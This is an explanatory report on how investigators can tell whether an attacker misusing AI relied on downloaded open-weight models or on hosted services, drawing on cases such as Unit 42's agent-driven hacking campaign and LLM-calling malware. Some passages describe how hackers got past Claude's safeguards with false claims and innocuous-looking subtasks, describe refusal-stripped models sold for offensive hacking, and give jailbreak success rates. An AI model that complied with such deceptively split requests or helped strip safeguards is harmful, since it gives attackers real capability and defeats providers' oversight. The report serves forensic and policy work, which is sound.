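Investigators occasionally get an actor's files without seizing anything. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described such a case on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker was running an agent and sending it instructions through Telegram. In response to one instruction, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of an isolated folder. Anyone who found the server could read the configuration files, API keys, target lists, command history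 and the agent's session logs.

The hacker had set up four AI tools.

| Tool | Models configured | Where the requests went | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own API | Logs of autonomous attack attempts |
| Qwen Code | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax | Alibaba's API | Two sessions |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | A third-party proxy | Ten entries, nearly all checks of the model or connection |
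| Codex | GPT-5.4 | The same proxy company | Permission to work in exploit-development folders, but no chat logs |

For the autonomous attacks, the route is very clear. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but Hermes Agent sent its requests to the company's own servers, so taking away a local copy would have changed nothing. The model's identity is slightly less clear, because the report names DeepSeek but no version. Requests for Qwen went to its developer, Alibaba, while any requests for Kimi or GLM went to a company that hosted those models but did not develop them. For the two Western tools, the files show that the hacker had configured a proxy and what it was supposed to supply, but they cannot confirm that it used GPT-5.4.

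The autonomous attacks failed. In a session from 7 May 2026, the agent looked for a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, one of them running a vulnerable version, but the attack depended on settings the target lacked. The agent then moved on to n8n, which businesses use to automate routine work. It found 25,209 installations in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack required a form that accepted files without a login, and the agent could not find one.

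The hacker worked by hand to take data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network access, and to run commands on 11 installations of the programming tool Marimo. "Overall, they weren't very successful," Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. The article mentions the three organisations but not the Marimo installations.

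The surviving logs connect an open-weight model to the attacks that failed. The successful ones could have involved a closed model, because the hacker had given Codex full access to the folders for developing exploits. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns "notable" but could not verify that the hacker used Codex for them. The hacker had changed a setting to limit response storage, and the server had no chat logs. Somebody had also emptied the exploit folders and deleted a list of targets for a batch attack, so the victim count may be too low.

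OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that before Unit 42 got in touch, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The hacker therefore probably did try to use an OpenAI model for something forbidden. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't establish whether the model answered other requests, including harmless-looking ones that helped with an exploit.

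Unit 42 infers that Western providers' safeguards "likely" pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. OpenAI's refusals support that explanation, but the Claude Code records do not, because the hacker never got beyond testing the connection. Price or familiarity could explain the choice just as well.

### Prompts and keys inside malware

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs. This malware has to contain its prompts and a way to reach the model, usually an API key or a server address, and analysts can extract both. Keys from the large providers have recognisable formats, so analysts can tell from such a key which company's service the program would have called.

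SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The researchers found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and most probably came from careless developers. One program they found, which they named MalTerminal, used GPT-4 to write ransomware on request. They estimated its age from the OpenAI address it called, which the company had retired in November 2023. They found no sign that anyone had deployed it.

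The attackers who used the LameHug malware relied on an open-weight model without having their own copy. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that government bodies were receiving emails impersonating a ministry official. The attachment contained a program that sent fixed task descriptions to a model and ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) reports that the program reached the model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face's API. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

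The attackers needed only hosted access, but Hugging Face, which did not develop the model, could offer it because Alibaba had published the weights. As with the website that served stripped Heron, the finding depends on whether the investigator is asking what the attackers needed or what the host needed. The keys make the attackers harder to identify. SentinelLABS counted 284 Hugging Face keys across the LameHug samples, and all the keys had appeared in a collection of leaked credentials in 2023, so Hugging Face's records would list the requests under the names of people whose keys had leaked.

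In August 2025 the security company ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET (2025) reported that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b "locally via the Ollama API" to write the code that searched, copied and encrypted a victim's files. ESET later clarified, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the malware did not download the model and that an attacker could connect it to a server running Ollama elsewhere. "Locally" therefore didn't necessarily mean on the victim's computer.

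The samples came from a research project at New York University. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, and ESET found it without knowing its origin. ESET had already judged it to be a proof of concept or unfinished work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the program did not function outside the laboratory, so PromptLock is not an incident of misuse.

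Raz and colleagues report in their paper that they ran Ollama on a separate machine and connected it to the test computers over a local network. Two of the three simulated victims had 4 GB of memory and the third had 8 GB, too little to hold even the smaller model. The model was "local" in the sense that it ran on a server the researchers controlled. The program would also have worked with a commercial service, and an analyst with only the samples could not have told where an operator's server was.

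Raz and colleagues gave two reasons for testing only open-weight models. Commercial providers block ransomware-related requests and suspend the accounts behind them, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. They did not try a commercial service to check the first reason. Running the models on a private server did not remove every obstacle. They tested two models without altering them, and the larger, gpt-oss-120b, often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files. It succeeded in only 10 to 40% of runs, depending on the type of victim. The smaller model refused less often and succeeded in 90 to 100%.

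### Network records and provider logs

Firewalls and internet providers may keep records of which servers a computer contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged, but encryption normally hides the content. A connection to DeepSeek's API address identifies the developer and is good evidence that the user reached the model through that API. A connection to a company that hosts hundreds of models does not show which model was used. A download of tens of gigabytes from Hugging Face suggests that somebody fetched a large model, but does not show that they ran it.

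A local model can also serve other computers on the same network, so the machine used to cause the harm may not contain a model. LM Studio's server logs help identify that machine because, as Murtuza notes, they record the addresses of other devices that connected.

Traffic to an AI service does not prove that the actor used AI. Akamai found malware that hid its communications among requests to language models. It also cites another program, SesameOp, whose operators used OpenAI's API as a channel for controlling infected machines. An investigator who relied on the destination address alone could mistake either for AI-assisted hacking.

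The provider's logs are the best evidence of hosted use because they record which model answered each request and the actor cannot edit them. The provider may also have information that never reached the user's computer. Gruber and Hilgert found that developers of leading closed models return only summaries of a model's reasoning, so OpenClaw's files only partly explain why the agent acted as it did.

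To get these logs, investigators usually need a court order or similar legal demand, and they must know which company holds the logs and which account to name. An API key from a seized computer or a malware sample can identify both. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that malware's requests to AI services probably left an audit log that the services could investigate. Providers don't keep logs forever, so investigators should ask a provider to preserve them before seeking disclosure.

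An order to a provider may still produce little evidence. If the actor used a reseller, investigators also need the reseller's records to separate the actor's requests from those of other customers. If the company holding the records is in another country, investigators may depend on that country's courts or police to get them. If the provider finds no account in the suspect's name, that is only weak evidence that the suspect ran a local copy of the model, because the suspect may have used a stolen account or a different provider.

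### Identifying a model from its output

Sometimes investigators have only the picture, letter or program that caused the harm. This may help them identify the model, but it seldom shows how the user accessed the model, because the same weights produce similar output on a home computer and on a rented server.

Images are the easiest to trace. Some popular programs for running image models, including the Stable Diffusion web UI by AUTOMATIC1111, save the prompt, the generation settings and a short hash of the model inside each picture by default. They also save the seed, which determines the random noise the model starts from. This data suggests that somebody ran the model with that program, though a website may have run it. Many social media sites remove these details on upload, and anyone can edit them.

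An investigator can check the details by generating the image again. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the result should match the original except for small differences caused by software and graphics cards. A close match is strong evidence that the actor used that model, since another model would turn the same noise into a visibly different picture. But if the actor used a fine-tuned copy, the investigator needs that copy, and even a compressed version of the right model may produce a somewhat different image.

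Regenerating text to match the original rarely works, because chat programs normally pick words with some randomness and seldom save the seed. Raz and colleagues used a randomized setting, and their prototype wrote different code on every run. Gruber and Hilgert note that agents may also take different actions when given identical instructions.

The alternative for text is a classifier trained to recognise each model's writing patterns. Sun, Yin and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), trained one on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it identified the right source 97.1% of the time. The differences remained detectable after another model had rewritten or translated the answers. For C programs, *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports 95.4% accuracy, also with five candidate models.

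In both tests the right answer was always one of the five, which an investigator cannot assume. A classifier that was not trained on text from the true source will name the wrong model, perhaps with high confidence. Fine-tuning makes this worse because it can change the style the classifier learned to recognise. Compression only rounds the weights and probably changes the style less, but an accuracy figure for the original models does not apply to a stripped, compressed copy.

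Attributing a text to a particular model is also less reliable when that model wrote few of the texts being tested. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the letters that Heron writes and wrongly attributes 2% of other letters to it. If Heron wrote 100 of 10,000 threatening letters, the classifier would correctly attribute 95 letters to Heron and wrongly attribute 198 others to it, so only about a third of its attributions to Heron would be correct.

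A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer or host adds on purpose. In one common method for text, the software uses the preceding words and a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured before the model chooses each word, then nudges the model towards that half. Text without the watermark contains favoured words about half the time. Anyone with the key can count them and calculate

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

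where T is the number of words and g the number of favoured ones. A 200-word letter with 140 favoured words has a z of about 5.7, which chance alone would produce less than once in ten million letters. If someone edits the letter and only 115 favoured words remain, z falls to 2.1, and about one unmarked letter in 50 would score as high.

The software adds this watermark, so people who run their own copy of a model can turn it off, as Casper and colleagues note. A hosting company's watermark is therefore one of the few features of a text that can indicate how the model was accessed. Its absence proves little, because the host may not have used one.

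Developers can also build a watermark into a model by training it to behave unusually or by adding a faint pattern to its weights. Investigators need the weights to find such a pattern. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks meant to survive in open-weight models became undetectable after fine-tuning, compression, merging with another model or pruning, which removes some of the weights. Users often combine several of these changes, and researchers have no standard test of how well watermarks survive the combination. Casper and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of 16 models and found no method reported for tracing any of them.

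Ancestry tests are more useful when the actor has altered a model. They compare two models and estimate whether one descends from the other. An investigator might use one on a stripped model from a seized computer, or on a website that sells access to a model under an invented name. Some tests compare the models' weights, and others compare only their answers. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena compared answers from more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Their test identified 80 to 90% of the related pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it identified were in fact related.

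Those models had at most 4 billion parameters (weights), a small fraction of the size of gpt-oss-120b. Ancestry tests are designed for ordinary fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list several situations that remain difficult. A merged model has more than one parent. A model trained on another's answers may have a different architecture, in which case there are no matching weights to compare. An owner may also disguise a model's origin. A positive result establishes only that two models are related, so an investigator who proves that a website's model descends from Heron still has to show that someone used that website to write the letters.

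### Camera sensors and planted clues

Courts and police have long dealt with a similar problem, tracing a photograph to the camera that took it. Small manufacturing flaws make some pixels in a camera's sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others. An examiner can isolate this pattern by averaging many photographs from one camera, then look for it in a disputed picture. *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested this method on more than a million photographs from nearly 7,000 cameras. The method missed 2.4% of the true matches when the threshold was set to allow about one false match in 42,000 comparisons.

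No method for attributing text to a language model has a record like that. Better methods also won't change the fact that every download of a model contains the same weights, whereas two cameras of the same make have different sensors. A picture can be traced to one person's camera, but a letter matched to Heron could have come from anyone who downloaded or rented the model. Only a copy with its own fine-tuning might be distinctive enough to narrow the search.

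Hackers also plant clues to mislead investigators. In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Microsoft's programming tools automatically add a block of data, called a header, to the programs they build. Part of Olympic Destroyer had the same header as earlier malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header described older tools than the ones that had produced the code, and concluded that someone had copied it to frame Lazarus. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

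Many of the clues to an AI model are even easier to forge. A hacker can type any model's name into a configuration file or an image's metadata, or leave an unused copy of an open-weight model on a computer to draw attention away from a stolen account. Investigators can compare each label with evidence that is harder to fake, as Kaspersky did. If malware contains the name gpt-oss-120b but the seized server that answered its requests has only 8 GB of memory, the name is probably false. If a provider's logs contain the text of extortion letters, timestamped just before the extortionist sent them, the models on the extortionist's laptop hardly matter.

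## Checking whether the actor had another route

An actor who ran a local copy of a model needed it only if nothing else would have worked. Reviewers faced a similar question in two official reviews of government surveillance. Intelligence agencies said that bulk data collection had helped them stop terrorists and other threats, and the reviewers, who in both cases could read the classified files, had to judge whether narrower methods would have worked just as well.

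### American telephone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, though not what people said, and keep them for five years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, investigated after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme in 2013. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) started from the government's own list of successes, which named 54 counterterrorism cases to which this programme or a second one, aimed at foreigners abroad, had contributed. Twelve of the 54 involved the phone records.

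The board studied all twelve and sorted what the records had contributed into seven categories. A case could count in more than one.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
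| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to stopping a plot | 0 |

The board then asked whether the FBI could have learned the same things by requesting one suspect's records from a phone company. It identified three advantages of bulk collection: speed, a longer history (companies had to keep records for only 18 months) and immediate access to the contacts of a suspect's contacts. Then it looked for cases where one of these advantages had changed the result.

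In 2009 Najibullah Zazi planned to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting emails. Phone records later revealed a previously unknown number belonging to an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about him. Agents did not arrest him until January 2010, months after they arrested Zazi, so getting the number quickly gained them nothing.

The government's strongest case concerned Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that Moalin's number was indirectly linked to a Somali number the NSA was tracking. The board thought the FBI might have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. It also doubted that the NSA needed everyone's records to find the contacts of one Somali number, though it conceded that conventional methods might have been slower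 or less likely to work.

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The government had chosen the cases to show the programme at its best, which makes this finding more convincing. But the board split three to two, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, and Rappler quotes one dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, rejecting the majority's analysis of the programme's effectiveness.

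### Britain's bulk powers

Two years later David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws for the government, examined four powers that Parliament was debating. The agencies already used three of them: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring communications records in bulk from phone and internet companies, and keeping large datasets about people, most of whom were of no interest to the agencies. They had never used the fourth, bulk hacking of devices.

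For *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, the agencies gave Anderson (2016) about 60 case studies. To test the agencies' summaries, his team read intelligence reports written at the time, questioned some 85 officials and obtained internal documents, including some that recorded failures. Anderson thought that even well-documented successes could not establish a power's overall value, so he also asked how often the agencies used each power and what had gone wrong.

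Because investigations usually combine many sources, Anderson asked whether a power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it, rather than whether it had produced a result on its own. His team then asked the officers involved about specific alternatives, such as a warrant against one person, a human agent or a request to a phone company.

Some alternatives would not have worked. When kidnappers took hostages in Afghanistan, bulk interception located them within 72 hours and revealed that the kidnappers might be about to kill them. Anderson concluded that without it, one or more hostages would very probably have died before a rescue. In other cases the alternatives would have worked less well. Managers at MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said they could still recruit agents without the large datasets, but less efficiently and at greater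 risk. The review found a proven case for the three powers in use and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for bulk hacking. The only evidence available for bulk hacking was hypothetical examples and the results of narrower hacking operations.

The campaign group Liberty objected that Anderson had not tested whether the powers were necessary. The objection is partly fair, because a power can contribute significantly to a result, and be faster than any alternative, without being necessary for it. But Anderson did check the alternatives case by case.

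### Why the two reviews disagreed

The reviewers assessed different powers. The FBI could already demand records from American phone companies, so it had a good substitute for bulk collection. British agencies often needed to intercept people overseas, where a company might answer slowly or not at all. Anderson accepted the American finding but declined to apply it to Britain's bulk acquisition of records, which the agencies used far more often and for more purposes. He also pointed out that the American board had judged the second US programme valuable, and that this programme closely resembled British bulk interception.

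The reviewers also measured value differently. The American board gave little weight to the five cases in which phone records only suggested that a threat had no US connection. Anderson saw "clear value" in ruling out suspects, because it freed officers for other work. The board credited speed only where it had changed a result, while Anderson counted it against an alternative method if it was slower. Two reviewers using these standards could agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about its value.

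An investigator of AI misuse can therefore reuse the method but not either conclusion. Whether API access would have been a good substitute for a local copy of the model depends on which providers the actor could use, just as the value of bulk records depended on which companies would answer a request.

### An inventory of alternatives

The reviews suggest a procedure for a single incident:

1. Fix the date, the task and the outcome to explain.
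2. List the other routes open to the actor on that date.
3. Ask of each route whether it was available, capable of the task, affordable and known to the actor.
4. List what the local copy offered that the other routes did not, and look for evidence that the incident depended on it.
5. If the actor's requests survive, try them on the other models.

At least six alternatives belong on the list. Which of them count depends on the counterfactual, because some hosted services would not exist if a developer had not published the weights.

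| Alternative | What would rule it out | Would it remain with no open-weight equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model that the actor could mislead | It refuses, or the provider intervenes too early | Yes |
| A reseller | It is a fraud, or its supplier cuts it off | Only if it resells a closed model |
| A stolen account | The owner or provider notices | Only if it gives access to a closed model |
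| An API serving a stripped model | Nobody offered it yet, or the host blocks the task | No, unless an older model would do |
| A weaker model | It cannot do the hardest part of the task | Yes |
| No AI | The actor lacks the skill, time or helpers | Yes |

A model's availability can change within days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everybody. It returned on 1 July, according to *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a report by the security company ThreatDown. Fable 5 was therefore not an alternative for a crime committed on 20 June, though another closed model might have been. A model's weights can also come out later than its announcement. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but published its weights only on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).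 Barring a leak, nobody outside the company and its partners had a local copy before then.

To judge capability, an investigator should look at the hardest step that AI performed in the incident. In the clinic case, the extortionist asked Heron to read medical records and write threatening letters. A much weaker model could have written letters, but it might have missed the details in the records that made the letters frightening. The extortionist could also have sent every patient the same letter without using AI, so the investigator has to ask whether fewer patients would have paid in that case.

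Cost can count for or against a local copy, depending on the model's size. ThreatDown considers a free model on the criminal's own machine an easy choice over GhostGPT, a criminal service that costs $50 a week, and that is true of small models. But GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB to run, according to KIberblick, so a criminal with an ordinary computer would find it far cheaper to rent access than to buy the hardware. Either cost would matter little to a state agency.

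An actor's knowledge is the hardest of the four to establish. Useful traces include payments, bookmarks, forum posts and old accounts. An actor is unlikely to have been unaware of the better-known services, because ThreatDown found criminal AI tools listed on Google, with pricing pages and checkouts. The best evidence is a failed attempt. If an actor switched to a local copy after a closed model refused their requests, the investigator knows that the actor considered the closed model and has some idea why it failed. In the Unit 42 case, OpenAI's refusals might suggest a similar switch, though to DeepSeek's API rather than a local copy.

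The weights were necessary only if every alternative would have failed. The probability of that cannot exceed the probability of failure for the alternative least likely to fail. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 90% chance that a closed model would have failed the extortionist, a 70% chance that a reseller would have, and a 40% chance that a hosted stripped model would have. The probability that the extortionist needed the local copy is then at most 40%, however the failures are related.

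### Closed models, resellers and stripped models for hire

Attackers have already used alternatives to downloadable weights. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

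Claude's weights are not public, so the hackers did all this through a hosted service. They got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The campaign is strong evidence that serious hacking did not require downloadable weights in 2025. But using someone else's servers exposed the hackers to detection. Anthropic eventually noticed their sustained activity and banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation. An actor who needed six months without interruption could not have relied on this route.

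These hackers were well funded and organised, so a lone criminal might not have done as well. ThreatDown offers some evidence that less expert attackers can also use closed models. In early 2026, an attacker with no experience of industrial control systems used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, but failed to get into the control systems of a water utility in Monterrey.

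The route may also have narrowed since the espionage campaign, after which Anthropic improved its detection of hacking. A year later, its researchers tested simple ways of getting round safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that none worked against safeguarded Claude models, while the same methods worked against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and simple methods in a simulation are a weaker test than a patient group with a convincing story. But the result for GLM-5.3 suggests that an ordinary hosted copy might have been enough for many actors, as with GLM-5.2.

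Resellers are easy to find but not always genuine. ThreatDown examined the websites of several services that sell AI to criminals and concluded that most offer a mainstream model with a way round its safeguards, marked-up access to somebody else's API, or nothing. Models that criminals had trained from scratch were extremely rare. Because some sellers deliver nothing, an advertisement is poor evidence that a route was available, and an investigator should look for customers who received a working service. The suppliers behind the four services in ThreatDown's chart included Anthropic and xAI, but also DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish weights. Until investigators know which model a reseller supplied, they cannot tell whether the reseller would have had anything to sell without open weights.

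An actor can also pay to use a model whose refusals someone else has removed. On 31 August 2026, three days after Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a version with most of its refusals removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertises it for offensive hacking and security testing, and that it still refuses to write about self-harm or child sexual abuse. Customers cannot download the altered weights, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). They use the model through an API or, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a web browser. The company does not require a standard identity check.

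Since September 2026, an actor who wanted a capable model that rarely refuses has not had to download one. This makes it harder to argue that a particular attacker needed a local copy, though Abliteration itself still needed the weights, as did the website that served stripped Heron. Closing Abliteration would not have removed the route, because a service that forwards requests to other hosts lists stripped versions of GLM-5.3 from several providers on its product page.

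### What only the weights offer

The American board's method is a good model for the next step. The board accepted that bulk collection had advantages in speed, history and breadth, then checked whether any of them had affected the twelve cases. A local copy has five advantages that can be checked in the same way.

| Advantage | Evidence that the incident depended on it | Nearest hosted substitute |
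|---|---|---|
| Lasting alteration | The original model refuses the task and the altered copy performs it | An API serving a stripped model |
| Private retraining | Training files on the actor's disk, and output that the original model cannot match | A fine-tuning service, whose operator can see the training data |
| Offline use | The model worked while its computer had no connection | None |
| No provider record | Investigators had no other quick way to find the actor | A host that does not store requests |
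| No withdrawal | The actor carried on after a ban or shutdown that would have stopped a hosted user | Several accounts with different hosts |

WYSU (2026) reports that permanently removing a model's safeguards used to take time and expertise but has recently become much easier. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face labeled as lacking safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. That count doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or how many used them for crime. If a suspect used one of these models, the investigator should also run the recovered requests on the original release. If the original answers them just as usefully, the alteration made no difference.

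An actor might privately retrain a model on photographs of one person or on a company's stolen emails. Retraining usually leaves a dataset, a training script and either a new set of weights or a small file of changes to the old ones. The investigator can run the model with and without the changes and compare the results. If the retrained model made convincing pictures of the victim and the original could not, the retraining mattered. The actor could have used a commercial fine-tuning service instead only if its operator would have accepted those photographs.

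**Offline use** is the only advantage of downloadable weights that a hosted service can't match, but few crimes seem to require it. Most computers are online, and an extortionist has to connect to send demands. If connection logs show that the computer running the model was online throughout, the actor could have worked offline but didn't. The clearest exception would be malware that carries its own model into a network with no internet access. ThreatDown says the newest malware runs models on its victims' machines, but gives no example.

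**No provider record.** To find out whether the lack of a provider's log helped the actor, the investigator can reconstruct how the police found the actor and estimate when a log would have led them there. If a bank transfer identified the extortionist on the second day, the lack of a log did not help conceal them. Some hosted services also keep no useful log. According to famesystems, Abliteration by default stores neither requests nor answers, so it would have only operational data, such as the time of a request, to give the police. Someone who chose a local copy only for secrecy might have found such a host nearly as good.

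Providers can ban a user or shut down a hosted model, but they can't withdraw weights that someone has downloaded. The investigator can judge whether this mattered by comparing how long the crime took with how long providers usually take to react. A crime that took one afternoon would probably have been over before any ban, while one that took several months would have had to survive repeated bans and perhaps an interruption like the one that took Fable 5 offline for over two weeks. Even then, an actor with accounts at several hosts might have lost only a few hours each time.

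### The replay test

In a replay test, investigators run an actor's recovered requests on other models to see whether those models would have met the actor's needs. They need the full exchange, including any instructions the actor's software added and any files the model read, because a request without its context may get a different answer. They also need the providers' permission, since a replay looks like misuse.

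Investigators should include the original model in the test. If it no longer produces anything like the output in the incident, they have probably lost some of the context, and the failure of the other models means little. Whoever judges the answers should not know which model wrote them. They should assess whether each answer would have been useful to the actor, because a model that does not refuse may still write a program that does not run.

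Providers eventually switch off old closed models, and newer ones may be more capable or more cautious than anything the actor could have used. Open-weight models do not have this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. A replay is therefore more reliable for comparing two open-weight models than for comparing the actor's model with the closed models of the time, which is usually the comparison that matters.

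The filters around a model may have changed since the incident even if the model has not. Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting hacking in response to the espionage campaign, so if investigators replayed the hackers' requests today and Claude refused them all, that would not show that it refused them in 2025. A provider can sometimes help by restoring an old configuration for the test or by searching its logs for similar requests from the week of the incident.

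**Random variation.** The same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time, so a single attempt settles little. Suppose a closed model fails in all of 20 independent attempts. The highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is the value of p for which

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14% per attempt. At that rate, an actor who can keep trying may succeed.

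| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Twenty failures are therefore compatible with an actor who would almost certainly have succeeded within 20 tries. It takes about 300 failures to lower the upper bound on the success rate per try to 1%.

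The calculation assumes, somewhat unrealistically, that the attempts are independent and that the actor would have done the same thing each time. Sending one request 300 times measures how the model responds to that wording, but a person who was refused would have tried another approach. The recovered requests were also written for the actor's own model, which may have complied without special wording. For both reasons, a replay tends to underestimate what the actor could have got from a closed model.

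**Account-level bans.** Providers judge accounts as well as single requests, so a replay can overstate the access an actor had. In the espionage campaign, each task looked harmless, but the overall pattern exposed the hackers. Someone who replayed a few of the tasks from a fresh account might have found that Claude performed them all, and would have missed the ban that followed. A replay can also understate access. If the provider blocks the investigators' account after the fifth attempt, the remaining failures all result from that one decision and are not independent evidence.

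Suppose investigators in the clinic case replay 50 of the extortionist's requests on a closed model from the same month, and it writes a usable letter in 30 of them. This would show that the extortionist did not need a local copy to write a threatening letter. It would not show whether one account could have produced 4,000 letters in two days. To find that out, the investigators would have to ask the provider how soon it had shut down accounts used in the same way.

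## Uplift studies that compare weights with API access

A replay test can show that a hosted model would have answered an actor's requests, but not that the actor would have succeeded with the answers. To study success, researchers give people the same task with different tools and compare how well they do. They usually call the improvement from access to a model "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies that the model helps. A good uplift study could supply the success rates needed to estimate the probability of necessity. However, the main trials of 2025 and 2026 compared AI with no AI, rather than downloadable weights with API access.

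### Why a comparison with search is not enough

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a typical trial. They recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people of similar experience and randomly chose one from each pair to use Claude Code running an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same practice network. Of the 20 people with the model, 13 got into the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it.

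If there is no confounding, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is (0.65 − 0.15)/0.65, or about 0.77. A tester who got in with the model therefore probably needed it. But this bound is for needing a language model, not for needing one with public weights. If a third group had used a closed model through an API and 13 of them had also got in, the lower bound for the weights would be zero. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing, so a closed model might have done worse, but they did not test one.

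Many studies of AI risk measure capability or willingness rather than uplift. Capability is what a model can do when it cooperates fully, and willingness is how often it cooperates with a harmful request. Uplift also depends on the user, who may ask poor questions or trust a wrong answer. In *Beyond Automation*, the same model working alone found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person in either group, but never reached the internal network. In biology, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models frequently scored higher alone than novices did with a model's help.

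Modifying an open-weight model can change both its capabilities and how often it complies with harmful requests, but only a trial with human participants can show how much either change affects what they achieve.

### A trial with four groups

A trial that addressed the question would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

1. Search only, with no AI.
2. A safeguarded API, meaning the best closed models on sale at the time, with their usual refusals, monitoring and bans.
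3. An open-weight model as its developer released it.
4. A stripped copy of that model, or one retrained for the task.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded API and search | Uplift that exists whether or not anyone publishes weights |
| Unaltered open-weight model and safeguarded API | The combined effect of a different model and different safeguards |
| Altered and unaltered open-weight model | The effect of altering the model |
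| Altered open-weight model and safeguarded API | What the weights add for someone whose only other option is a closed model |

The last comparison comes closest to the counterfactual in which no open-weight equivalent exists. To test the counterfactual in which only this actor lacks a local copy, researchers could split the fourth group so that half run the altered model themselves and half use it through a website. If both halves do equally well, having the weights made no difference to success, though it might still have helped a real actor avoid detection.

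Researchers also have to decide who sets up the model. If they provide a working copy, participants skip the work of finding, installing and running it, which some people might be unable to do. Researchers could instead have participants install the model on laboratory computers that nobody can copy it from.

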